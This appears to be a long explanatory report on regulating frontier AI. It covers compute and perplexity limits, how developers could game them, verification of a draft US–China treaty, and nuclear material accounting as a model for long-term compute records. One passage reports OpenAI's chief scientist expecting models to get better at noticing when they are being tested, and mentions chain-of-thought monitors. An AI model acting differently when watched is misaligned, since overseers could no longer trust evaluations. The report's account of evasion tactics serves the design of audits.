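OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT version. GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers made much more post-training worthwhile by training models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training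 compute.

OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Post-training requires good data and many experiments, which take longer on a large model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance. A regulator that used cost as a proxy for compute would record an 89% fall between two equally capable models. If the limit allowed 50% growth, the next model could cost up to $33 million measured from the cheaper model, or $303 million measured from the more expensive one.

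OpenAI's total computing grew in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on reported projections. Measured growth would have been about 80% under a limit on the company's yearly total, but negative under a limit per generation.

### Point releases and shared base models

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, four months after GPT-5. GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed, and by November 2026 the numbering had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator would want to know which of these had a new base model (the model after pre-training) and which were an old base model with more post-training.

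Outsiders can partly work this out from figures OpenAI published in November, which show how well 13 of its base models predict code. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the bases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He dates the renewed improvement in pre-training to GPT-5.3, and notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. The base model therefore didn't necessarily improve with each new whole-number version, and could improve between them.

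Similar scores don't prove that two models share a base model, because separate training runs can reach the same level. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026, on LessWrong) raises the possibility that an unreleased OpenAI model shares its pre-training with GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is a guess based on the labels on OpenAI's chart. An auditor would need OpenAI's own records to check it.

Even with those records, the total growth allowed by a limit per base model would depend on how many base models the developer chose to train. A series of 13 models has 12 steps, so at 50% growth per step, the last model could use 130 times as much compute as the first. OpenAI's series covers about four years, and a limit of 50% a year would allow only fivefold growth in that time.

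Measurement error would complicate a limit on measured capability per release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 on an index that combines many tests, with an uncertainty range of 149.0 to 157.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks earlier, scored 154.0. An index that can't clearly separate rival companies' models will often fail to separate successive updates of the same model.

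### Training without an end date

Under continuous training, a developer keeps training a model from its latest checkpoint and releases updated versions along the way, without ever having to declare the model finished.

Reinforcement learning is well suited to continuous training. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the reinforcement learning behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model as optimised for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In a log-linear climb, each doubling of the number of steps brings the same improvement. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds three points on a test, going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds another three. Each point takes more steps than the last, but the training is not complete at any step. The developer stops when it wants the chips for something else, and can resume later.

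In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase such post-training tenfold every four months, though probably not for much more than a year. Suppose a developer starts with a base model that has 100 units of pre-training and makes three versions from it at four-month intervals, with 1, 10 and 100 units of post-training. The last version has 200 units of training in total, nearly twice as much as the first, but a regulator that compared only pre-training runs would record no growth.

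Suppose another developer finishes a 60-unit base model on 1 January, then adds 5 units of training every month and releases each result. After a year, the model has received 120 units of training.

| What the auditor compares | Growth recorded |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run with the next | None, because there is only one |
| Each monthly version with the version before | 8% at first, 4% by the end of the year |
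| The largest model on 1 January with the largest a year earlier | 100% |

Only the yearly comparison would reveal a breach of a 50% limit. For this comparison, the auditor takes a calendar snapshot, recording the cumulative compute in every set of weights the developer holds, released or not. The auditor doesn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, a question EU law settles with its one-third test. A developer could still keep two models apart until the day after the snapshot and then merge them, so it would be better to take a snapshot every month and compare it with the one from the same month a year earlier.

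The regulator could instead require developers to register every version before they deploy it, along with the checkpoint it came from and the compute they have added since. An auditor could then compare any version with the largest one in use twelve months earlier. Registration would be more work for a company that tests dozens of slightly different versions on its customers, but it would let the auditor find a model that exists only between two snapshots.

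The register has to include versions that only the developer's own staff use. METR recently studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Results from unreleased models contradict the view that progress jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

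### Pachocki's essay on perplexity

Snapshots and registers still measure compute, so they miss improvements from better methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would instead measure how well the model predicts. OpenAI published his essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026, along with its base models' scores.

Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pre-training, and that later techniques mainly harness it. He calls the pre-trained model a compressor, because a system that predicts data well can store it in less space. He considers progress in pre-training the key to understanding how AI is advancing.

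His measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test data, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

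log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

Here p1 to pN are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity would be 0.77. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every such token a probability of 100% would score 0.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each score. The middle column shows each score as the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token.

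| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

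Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He thinks research on AI itself could change as abruptly as mathematics did, with many fundamental advances in pre-training in quick succession "as soon as 2027". AI will probably help with safety research too, but he doubts that safety research will move fast enough to keep up. He also expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

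The common limits he proposes would therefore hold until developers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The industry would set a first limit and specify what developers must achieve before passing it, then agree on further limits. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki has not set a first limit or date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). The proposal also does not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

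The proposal sets a series of fixed thresholds that developers could pass only when safety work succeeds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls this a "speed limit", but the proposal contains no yearly rate. Developers could move on to the next limit as soon as they reached the safety milestone, even if that took only a week, and would have to stay where they were indefinitely if they never reached it.

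An auditor would need only a model's current score to check compliance, and developers would have no baseline to inflate. But developers could accumulate ideas and chips while they waited at one limit, then move to the next as soon as they were allowed to. They would also have a strong commercial reason to declare the milestone met.

### The sudden drop in 2026

OpenAI's scores also show how hard it would be to turn perplexity into a yearly limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

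gw thinks the most likely explanation is mundane. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used the chips it had accumulated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* lends this some support, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

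If this is right, the drop resembles the jump a developer could make with saved allowances. Improvements accumulated while the score barely moved, then showed up in it within a few months. A yearly limit on the score would have forced OpenAI to introduce them gradually. But that limit would have been hard to set, because little in the record up to 2025 suggested such a drop was coming.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports this and doubts it, but concedes it's possible because OpenAI admits that its sample of test data is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

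Equal steps on this scale may also differ in importance. Some of the code in any test is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows its value. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 17%. Mint's *Explained* quotes his warning that smaller gains near the floor will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A constant yearly reduction could therefore become more dangerous over time.

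### How a developer could look worse at prediction

Companies normally try to make their models look good on tests, but under a perplexity limit, a developer close to the threshold would want its base model to look worse.

A developer's simplest option for gaming the limit is to leave the base model alone and improve everything else. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, though their base models scored almost the same. Mowshowitz says a measure that covers only pre-training misses "at least half the picture". A developer could also relabel the last part of pre-training as post-training and submit an earlier checkpoint for the test, since the boundary between the two phases is already blurred.

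The choice of test data gives a developer nearly as much freedom. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual single perplexity score combines many kinds of text, and introduces a benchmark that separates 546 of them. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on one kind of code and 1.00 on another. A test with equal amounts of both gives 0.85, while one with four times as much of the harder kind as the easier kind gives 0.94, a difference larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

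Even if a regulator sets the test data, the developer still chooses what to train on. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI excluded its internal code from training so that it could serve as a clean test. Under a limit, a developer might also remove all similar code from pre-training, then teach the model that material afterwards. The score measured after pre-training would then understate the finished model's ability.

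Models would be difficult to compare even if their developers were honest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated how much recent progress came from better training data and how much from better model design. They used ordinary benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed dataset because their models had been trained on different data. In their small experiments, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. If the same is true of large models, much of their progress comes from changes in training data, which make perplexity scores hard to compare.

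A model's average loss per token also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose one company's software splits a 1,200-byte file into 400 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.76, or 304 in total. Another company's software splits the same file into 300 longer tokens. If its model gives the whole file exactly the same probability, its total loss is also 304, but its average is 1.01, which would make it look weaker than GPT-3.5. A developer could use longer tokens to stay above a limit, unless the regulator measured the loss per byte, which is the same for both models.

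A developer could also make its model underconfident. If a model choosing between two possible tokens gives its top choice a 90% probability and is right 90% of the time, its log-perplexity is 0.33. If an engineer adjusts the final calculation so that the top choice gets only 70%, the log-perplexity rises to 0.44, although the model makes the same choices. The engineer can undo the change after the test. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities could catch this by trying different adjustments and recording the lowest log-perplexity.

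Finally, a developer could hold back its best checkpoint. The loss usually falls quickly when engineers lower the learning rate at the end of a run, and averaging the weights of several checkpoints has a similar benefit. If the limit were 0.70, a developer could stop at 0.71 while the learning rate was still high, submit that checkpoint, then lower the learning rate in private. The limit would have to apply to every set of weights the developer made, including averages. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model, so a company can report scores for models it hasn't released. To check that a list of models is complete, an auditor would still have to know what the company's chips had been doing.

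### Responses from other laboratories

Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison so far. Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data, and its model divides text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other laboratories might need to report their scores in bits per byte, and that the industry would also need other test data.

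OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supports common limits and called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind are more cautious and say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports.

Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to publish its scores, even if at first they can only be compared between models from the same company. He accepts that OpenAI's mathematical results improved suddenly after the upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76, but questions whether lower perplexity was the cause, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute. That would help a regulator see how much progress came from larger training runs, which a compute limit can slow, and how much came from better methods, which it can't.

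In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus said perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on.

Anthropic hasn't published its scores. It has said it prefers tests of capabilities, but according to Mowshowitz it hasn't named a specific alternative. He thinks US securities law may explain some of the silence. The company recently listed its shares and is in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors could ask why such an important number wasn't in its prospectus.

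## A draft treaty with fixed compute thresholds: what chips and inspectors would have to track

A regulator has to find out how a company has used its chips, whether it limits compute or perplexity. Researchers have studied this problem mainly for fixed compute thresholds, often with a treaty between the United States and China in mind. Much of what they propose would also work for a growth-rate limit, but chips and inspectors would have to do more.

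### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to build it safely. They concede that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

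The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is one unit in the earlier example and about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors representing the US and China must then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft also bans further training runs above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues compare these thresholds to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

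Governments would also have to find every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. They would register the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

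The 16-chip cutoff for registration fits the treaty's compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running well would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where training is forbidden. An owner with too few chips to register could therefore do a run that should have been monitored, but would need years to do a forbidden one.

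The article on training limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. In principle, a developer could train one model past 10^24 FLOP in a little over a hundred runs, each just small enough to need no approval. Another article might cover this tactic, since it restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and inspectors in declared facilities would probably notice the runs.

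The threshold is a fixed number of operations, so the best model allowed by the treaty would improve as algorithms improve. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms and let the treaty's technical body change the thresholds. The body's director could make an urgent change alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China approved it.

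### Compute accounting

Inspectors can't easily prove that a facility never trained a large model. Under compute accounting, the operator instead explains what its chips did for so much of the time that too little remains for a forbidden run. The idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, develop it in detail. In outline, it works like this:

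1. The inspector counts the chips and calculates how much chip time they had in the period.
2. The operator declares what the chips did and provides the code, data and checkpoints needed to check this.
3. The inspector tests a random sample of the declarations.
4. The inspector estimates how much chip time the declared work needed and subtracts it from the total.
5. The inspector compares the remainder with the chip time that a forbidden run would need.

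Suppose a facility has 1,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum in the usual 16-bit number format. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

1,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 = 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

The facility has 720,000 chip-hours in the month, just over the 694,000 or so that a forbidden run needs. If the operator can explain even 5% of that time, the rest is too little for its chips to have completed a forbidden run that month.

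Larger operators have to explain much more of their chip time, because the same forbidden run takes up a smaller part of it. The table shows the minimum they must explain to rule out a forbidden run within 30 days.

| Chips | Compute in 30 days | Must explain if the threshold is 10^24 FLOP | Must explain if it is 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.04 units | 4% | Nothing |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 90% | Nothing |
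| 100,000 | 104 | 99.0% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,037 | 99.9% | 90% |

A low threshold is therefore very hard to check at a large company. Baker and colleagues think that methods that watch chips from the outside work best for rules that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. An inspector who needed to account for 99.9% of chip time couldn't rely on them.

Unexplained chip time can also add up over months, because a secret run could resume from its last checkpoint. If the operator of the 1,000 chips leaves 5% of their time unexplained every month, the total is enough for a forbidden run after about 19 months. Inspectors therefore need to keep a running total of unexplained time, even under a fixed threshold. Such a slow run would be commercially unattractive, but a government with a secret project might accept the delay.

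The fourth step is technically the most difficult. Chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the inspector underestimates this percentage, the declared work appears to have taken longer than it did, and the operator could hide a secret run in the extra time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that the operator worked efficiently.

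That assumption puts an honest operator with mediocre engineers at a disadvantage. If the inspector assumes 50% of maximum speed and the operator achieved 30%, the declared work will appear to account for only 60% of the chip time, even though the operator declared everything. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators become more efficient.

Power sensors provide another check, because chips that draw more power than their declared work needs may be doing something else as well. But the power an operation needs varies with the type of work, the amount of data the chip moves and the temperature, so estimates based on power also have a margin of error.

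### How inspectors could check the declarations

To test a declared training run, the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the first with the declared code and data, and sees whether the result is close to the second. Suppose the operator has falsified a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints, and a re-run always exposes a false one. With n random re-runs, the chance of catching at least one is

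1 − (1 − f)^n

If an operator had falsified 5% of the segments, an inspector would have about a 95% chance of catching it by re-running 60 of them. The inspector would need to re-run about 300 to have the same chance if the operator had falsified only 1%.

A re-run doesn't always expose a false record, because an operator might construct a plausible record of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed further tests, such as requiring the developer to train on its data in a random order that it can't choose, but have only tried them in limited experiments. This requirement is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model often generates its training data during training. The re-runs also need a computer that the developer trusts not to leak the model and the inspector trusts to report accurate results.

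Connection limits are much simpler. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text send very little outside their group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything else. An inspector could check this physically without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart expect the limit to need only minor changes to existing technology. Better methods of training across many sites would make the limit less effective. The group would also have to be smaller under the draft treaty, because at the speed assumed above, 128 chips perform 1.6 units in a year.

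Network taps record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that an inspector can compare it with the declared work. A tap can't keep everything, because the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, and in some places much faster. Taps between servers are easier to install than taps between individual chips, but they reveal less. Baker and colleagues say that establishing from the recorded traffic that the chips ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

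The chips could also produce evidence themselves. Some already have secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording which code and data produced which model. The chip would also count its certificates, and the count could never go down, so a missing certificate would be obvious.

A limited, open-source version of such certificates exists. Their weakness is chip security. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

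*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys that the second processor uses to sign its reports. Many of these monitoring processors could combine their measurements to prove, for example, that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure.

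A chip with this kind of protection could also require a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it holds a valid licence. If licences expire, chips hidden from inspectors soon become useless. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

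Most of this hardware was not ready in 2025. Scher and Thiergart thought the great majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. However, one version of the sealed enclosure might take less than two years to design and test, and could then protect existing chips. Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that chip security good enough to resist governments that cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since it was published.

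Inspectors could start sooner with cameras, visits and interviews. Governments could also protect whistleblowers, since large AI projects involve many people who might report violations. Meta, for example, listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

### What a growth-rate limit adds

Now suppose the rule is the annual limit from the earlier example, under which a developer that used 100 units in year 0 may use 150 in year 1. The inspector has to know how much computing the chips did, when and for whom they did it, and how much the developer used in year 0.

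The first addition is a trustworthy clock. A developer that spreads 150 units evenly over the year uses almost 6 of them every two weeks. If it could set its chips' clocks wrong by two weeks, it could move those units, about 12% of its permitted increase, into the neighbouring year.

The inspector can establish when work was done without relying on the chip for the date. Baker and colleagues suggest making a program's results depend on a number that the inspector supplies, which proves that the operator produced them after receiving it. If the operator also sends the inspector intermediate results during the run, those results must have existed by the time they were sent. Baker and colleagues propose this to make records harder to fake, but under a growth-rate limit it would also place the work in the right year.

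The chips also need counters that keep their totals through restarts. Otherwise, someone could erase the evidence for that year by switching off the power. O'Gara and colleagues list counters that only go up, secure meters and clocks among the components of hardware-based verification. A standard 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would reach its maximum after about 13 hours at the speed assumed above, so it would have to count in larger steps.

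Under a fixed compute threshold, inspectors mainly need to know where sold chips went. If each company's past use sets its next limit, they also need to know how much computation the chips did before the sale. Suppose a developer sells 10,000 chips on 1 July, after the chips have performed 63 units of computation since January. If neither the seller nor the buyer reports those units, they go unrecorded. If both do, the same 63 units raise both companies' limits. The draft treaty requires approval for every transfer, which would give inspectors a chance to read the chips' counters at the handover.

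Broken chips are harder to account for. If a chip fails months after its last reading, an inspector enforcing a threshold can err on the side of caution by assuming that it ran at full speed until it failed. Under a limit based on past use, neither a high nor a low estimate is safe, because a high one uses up more of this year's allowance but increases next year's. The same applies to assumptions about how efficiently an operator used its chips.

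The inspector also has to convert between generations of chips. If a company replaces half its chips with ones that are 2.5 times as fast, its chip-hours stay the same but its computing rises by 75%.

Number formats can cause a similar error. The draft treaty counts operations either as they are or converted into 16-bit operations, whichever gives the higher total. This is a sensible way to enforce a ceiling, but it could miss growth. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two, while 16-bit and 8-bit operations would each count as one, so a developer that switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations without raising its recorded total.

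If the limit covers the cumulative compute used to make a model, the records must also link one year's outputs to the next year's inputs. Each certificate could include fingerprints of the checkpoints and generated data that the run started from, so that an inspector could look up the earlier certificates for those files. The inspector couldn't trace compute past a file without a certificate, such as a downloaded open model or one trained before the system began. The draft treaty largely avoids this problem by giving older models a separate limit on further training, so inspectors don't need to know how much compute has already gone into them.

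### Which mechanisms carry over

The chip register, the search for hidden data centres, the network taps and the re-running of declared work would be much the same under either kind of limit.

| Mechanism | Use under a fixed threshold | Change under a growth-rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Show which chips exist and where they are | Inspectors also read counters when chips change hands or fail |
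| Re-running declared work | Shows that the work took place | None, but smaller false declarations matter |
| Network taps | Compare chips' traffic with the declared work | None |
| Connection limits | Keep groups of chips out of large training runs | Much less useful |
| Signed certificates | Show how the developer made a model | Also need dates, operation totals and links to earlier files |
| Licences | Disable hidden chips | Could also limit the number of operations |

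Connection limits help less because a growth-rate limit permits large training runs, which need fast connections. Those connections look the same whether the developer uses 150 units or 170. Connection limits could still divide the chips that serve customers into separate groups, which would then need less scrutiny. But a hundred groups of 128 chips could perform 161 units of small training runs in a year, more than the developer's whole allowance. If the limit also counts generated data, these groups could produce that too, since generating text doesn't need fast connections between them.

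Licences might become more useful if a regulator issued them for a number of operations instead of a length of time, as with a prepaid electricity meter. The developer would receive 150 units for the year, divided among its chips, and each chip would stop when it had used up its share. Unused operations would have to expire, or they would build up on the meters as saved allowance.

A prepaid meter works well only if the limit covers everything the chips do. A developer with a licence for 4,000 units of compute, of which only 1,000 were meant for research, could use all 4,000 for research. Preventing this would require a way to classify the chips' computations, which is much harder than counting operations.

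A regulator could avoid the need for most of these records by limiting the number of new chips. An optional provision in the draft treaty would let the US and China cap annual production so that no country could build up a large reserve of computing power. Suppose the world has chips equal to a million H100s and scraps 200,000 of them a year. A cap of 300,000 new ones would limit growth to 10%. Inspectors could count the new chips at a few factories, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. However, the cap wouldn't stop one company from buying most of the new chips, or from moving its existing chips from customers to research.

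### Unexplained compute and the permitted increase

Under a fixed threshold, unexplained computing does no harm as long as it is too little for a forbidden run. Under a growth-rate limit, the regulator has to compare it with the permitted increase. If the developer may grow from 100 units to 150 in year 1 and auditors can't explain 5% of the total, the unexplained 7.5 units are 15% of the permitted increase. If the limit permits only 10% growth, 5% of the 110-unit total is 5.5 units, or 55% of the permitted increase.

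For an unexplained share u and permitted growth g, the general formula is

gap as a share of the permitted increase = u × (1+g)/g

The factor (1+g)/g also set the upper limit for a chain of annual training runs. It is large when growth is slow because most of the allowance is then the same as last year's, so a small error in the total can be as large as the increase.

| Permitted growth a year | Gap as a share of the increase if 5% is unexplained | Most that can go unexplained if the gap may be a tenth of the increase |
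|---|---|---|
| 58.5% (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 14% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 15% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 105% | 0.5% |

The problem is worse if the limit covers only research but the unexplained share applies to all the company's chips. For the developer with 4,000 units in total and 1,000 for research, an unexplained share of 5% is 200 units. That is 40% of the permitted increase in research if the limit is 50% growth, and twice the permitted increase if the limit is 10%.

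A fixed threshold tolerates more unexplained compute only if it is set high enough. The 7.5 unexplained units would be enough for seven runs at the draft treaty's limit, but for less than a tenth of one at California's threshold of 100 units.

A limit based on past use compares two yearly totals, so their errors combine, as they did with the EU's 30% margin. Even if each total is off by at most 5%, a reported increase of 50% could be anything from 36% to 66%. A reported increase of 10% could be anything from a slight decrease to a 22% increase.

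Auditors also have to catch developers that overstate their compute use. A developer that used 143 units in year 1 could report 150, an overstatement of just under 5%, and gain 10.5 units of allowance for year 2. It would get the benefit of wasting compute without paying for the electricity. An inspector who only looks for unexplained chip time might miss this, because the exaggerated work would appear to fill that time. Re-running the declared work or checking signed certificates would be a better test.

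A calendar schedule avoids much of this. Its limits don't depend on past use, so a developer gains nothing by exaggerating that use, and the auditor needs only this year's total and a reliable date for work done around New Year. A developer that hides an extra 5% gets ahead of the schedule by less than two months at 50% annual growth and by about six months at 10%. Its lead grows only if the hidden share grows. Auditors would need earlier years' records only if developers could save unused allowance, or if the schedule limited the compute accumulated in a model.

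## Nuclear material accounting: a model for compute records kept over years

Limits based on past use or on the compute accumulated in a model require records that stay reliable for years. Nuclear inspectors have long kept such records. They must determine how much plutonium a plant holds and whether small amounts have been disappearing since it opened.

### How inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides nuclear sites into areas and checks each area's balance separately. Usually once a year, the operator measures everything in the area, and inspectors compare the result with the records. They call the difference "material unaccounted for":

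material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste and radioactive decay. If a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and has 57 kg at the end of the period, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The measured closing stock becomes the next period's opening stock, so the operator can't start the new period from a more convenient figure.

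For countable items such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero. Where workers dissolve or grind the material, some difference is normal, because measurements are imprecise and powder sticks to equipment. The difference can be negative, which means the plant has more material than its records show.

The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. But at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, it expects an error of about 1%. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

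smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × amount handled

The factor of 3.29 gives a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For Japan's large Rokkasho plant, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg a year, about 30 times the IAEA's goal.

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of removing material. One is abrupt diversion, in which someone takes 8 kg or more of plutonium at once. A country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, and a yearly balance would come much too late to catch this, so inspectors also make interim checks. They have to watch for borrowing, in which an operator fills the gap with material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

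In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to 8 kg within one balance period. A patient thief could take less than that in each period, so inspectors also add up the unaccounted material over several periods. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg a year with a 1% error, or 8 kg, and someone takes 8 kg every year. By the formula, inspectors can reliably detect a loss in a single year only if it is at least 26 kg. But random errors partly cancel out, so over n years the detectable loss grows only to 26 × √n kg, while the stolen amount grows to 8 × n kg. The theft becomes detectable after 11 years, when the thief has 88 kg.

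Even this works only if the errors are random. If an instrument always reads 1% too low, the error also grows by 8 kg every year, and nobody can distinguish it from theft using the totals alone.

### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Two neighbouring plants at Tokai in Japan built up large discrepancies in their nuclear material accounts over several years. One made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, operators noticed that a lot of powder was sticking to the equipment. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that officials said it had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves).

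The operator had an instrument that measured the dust in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg on 69 kg. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out that 8 kg had been stolen, and it asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a US campaign group made the discrepancy public, then shut the plant down, recovered the dust and replaced the equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

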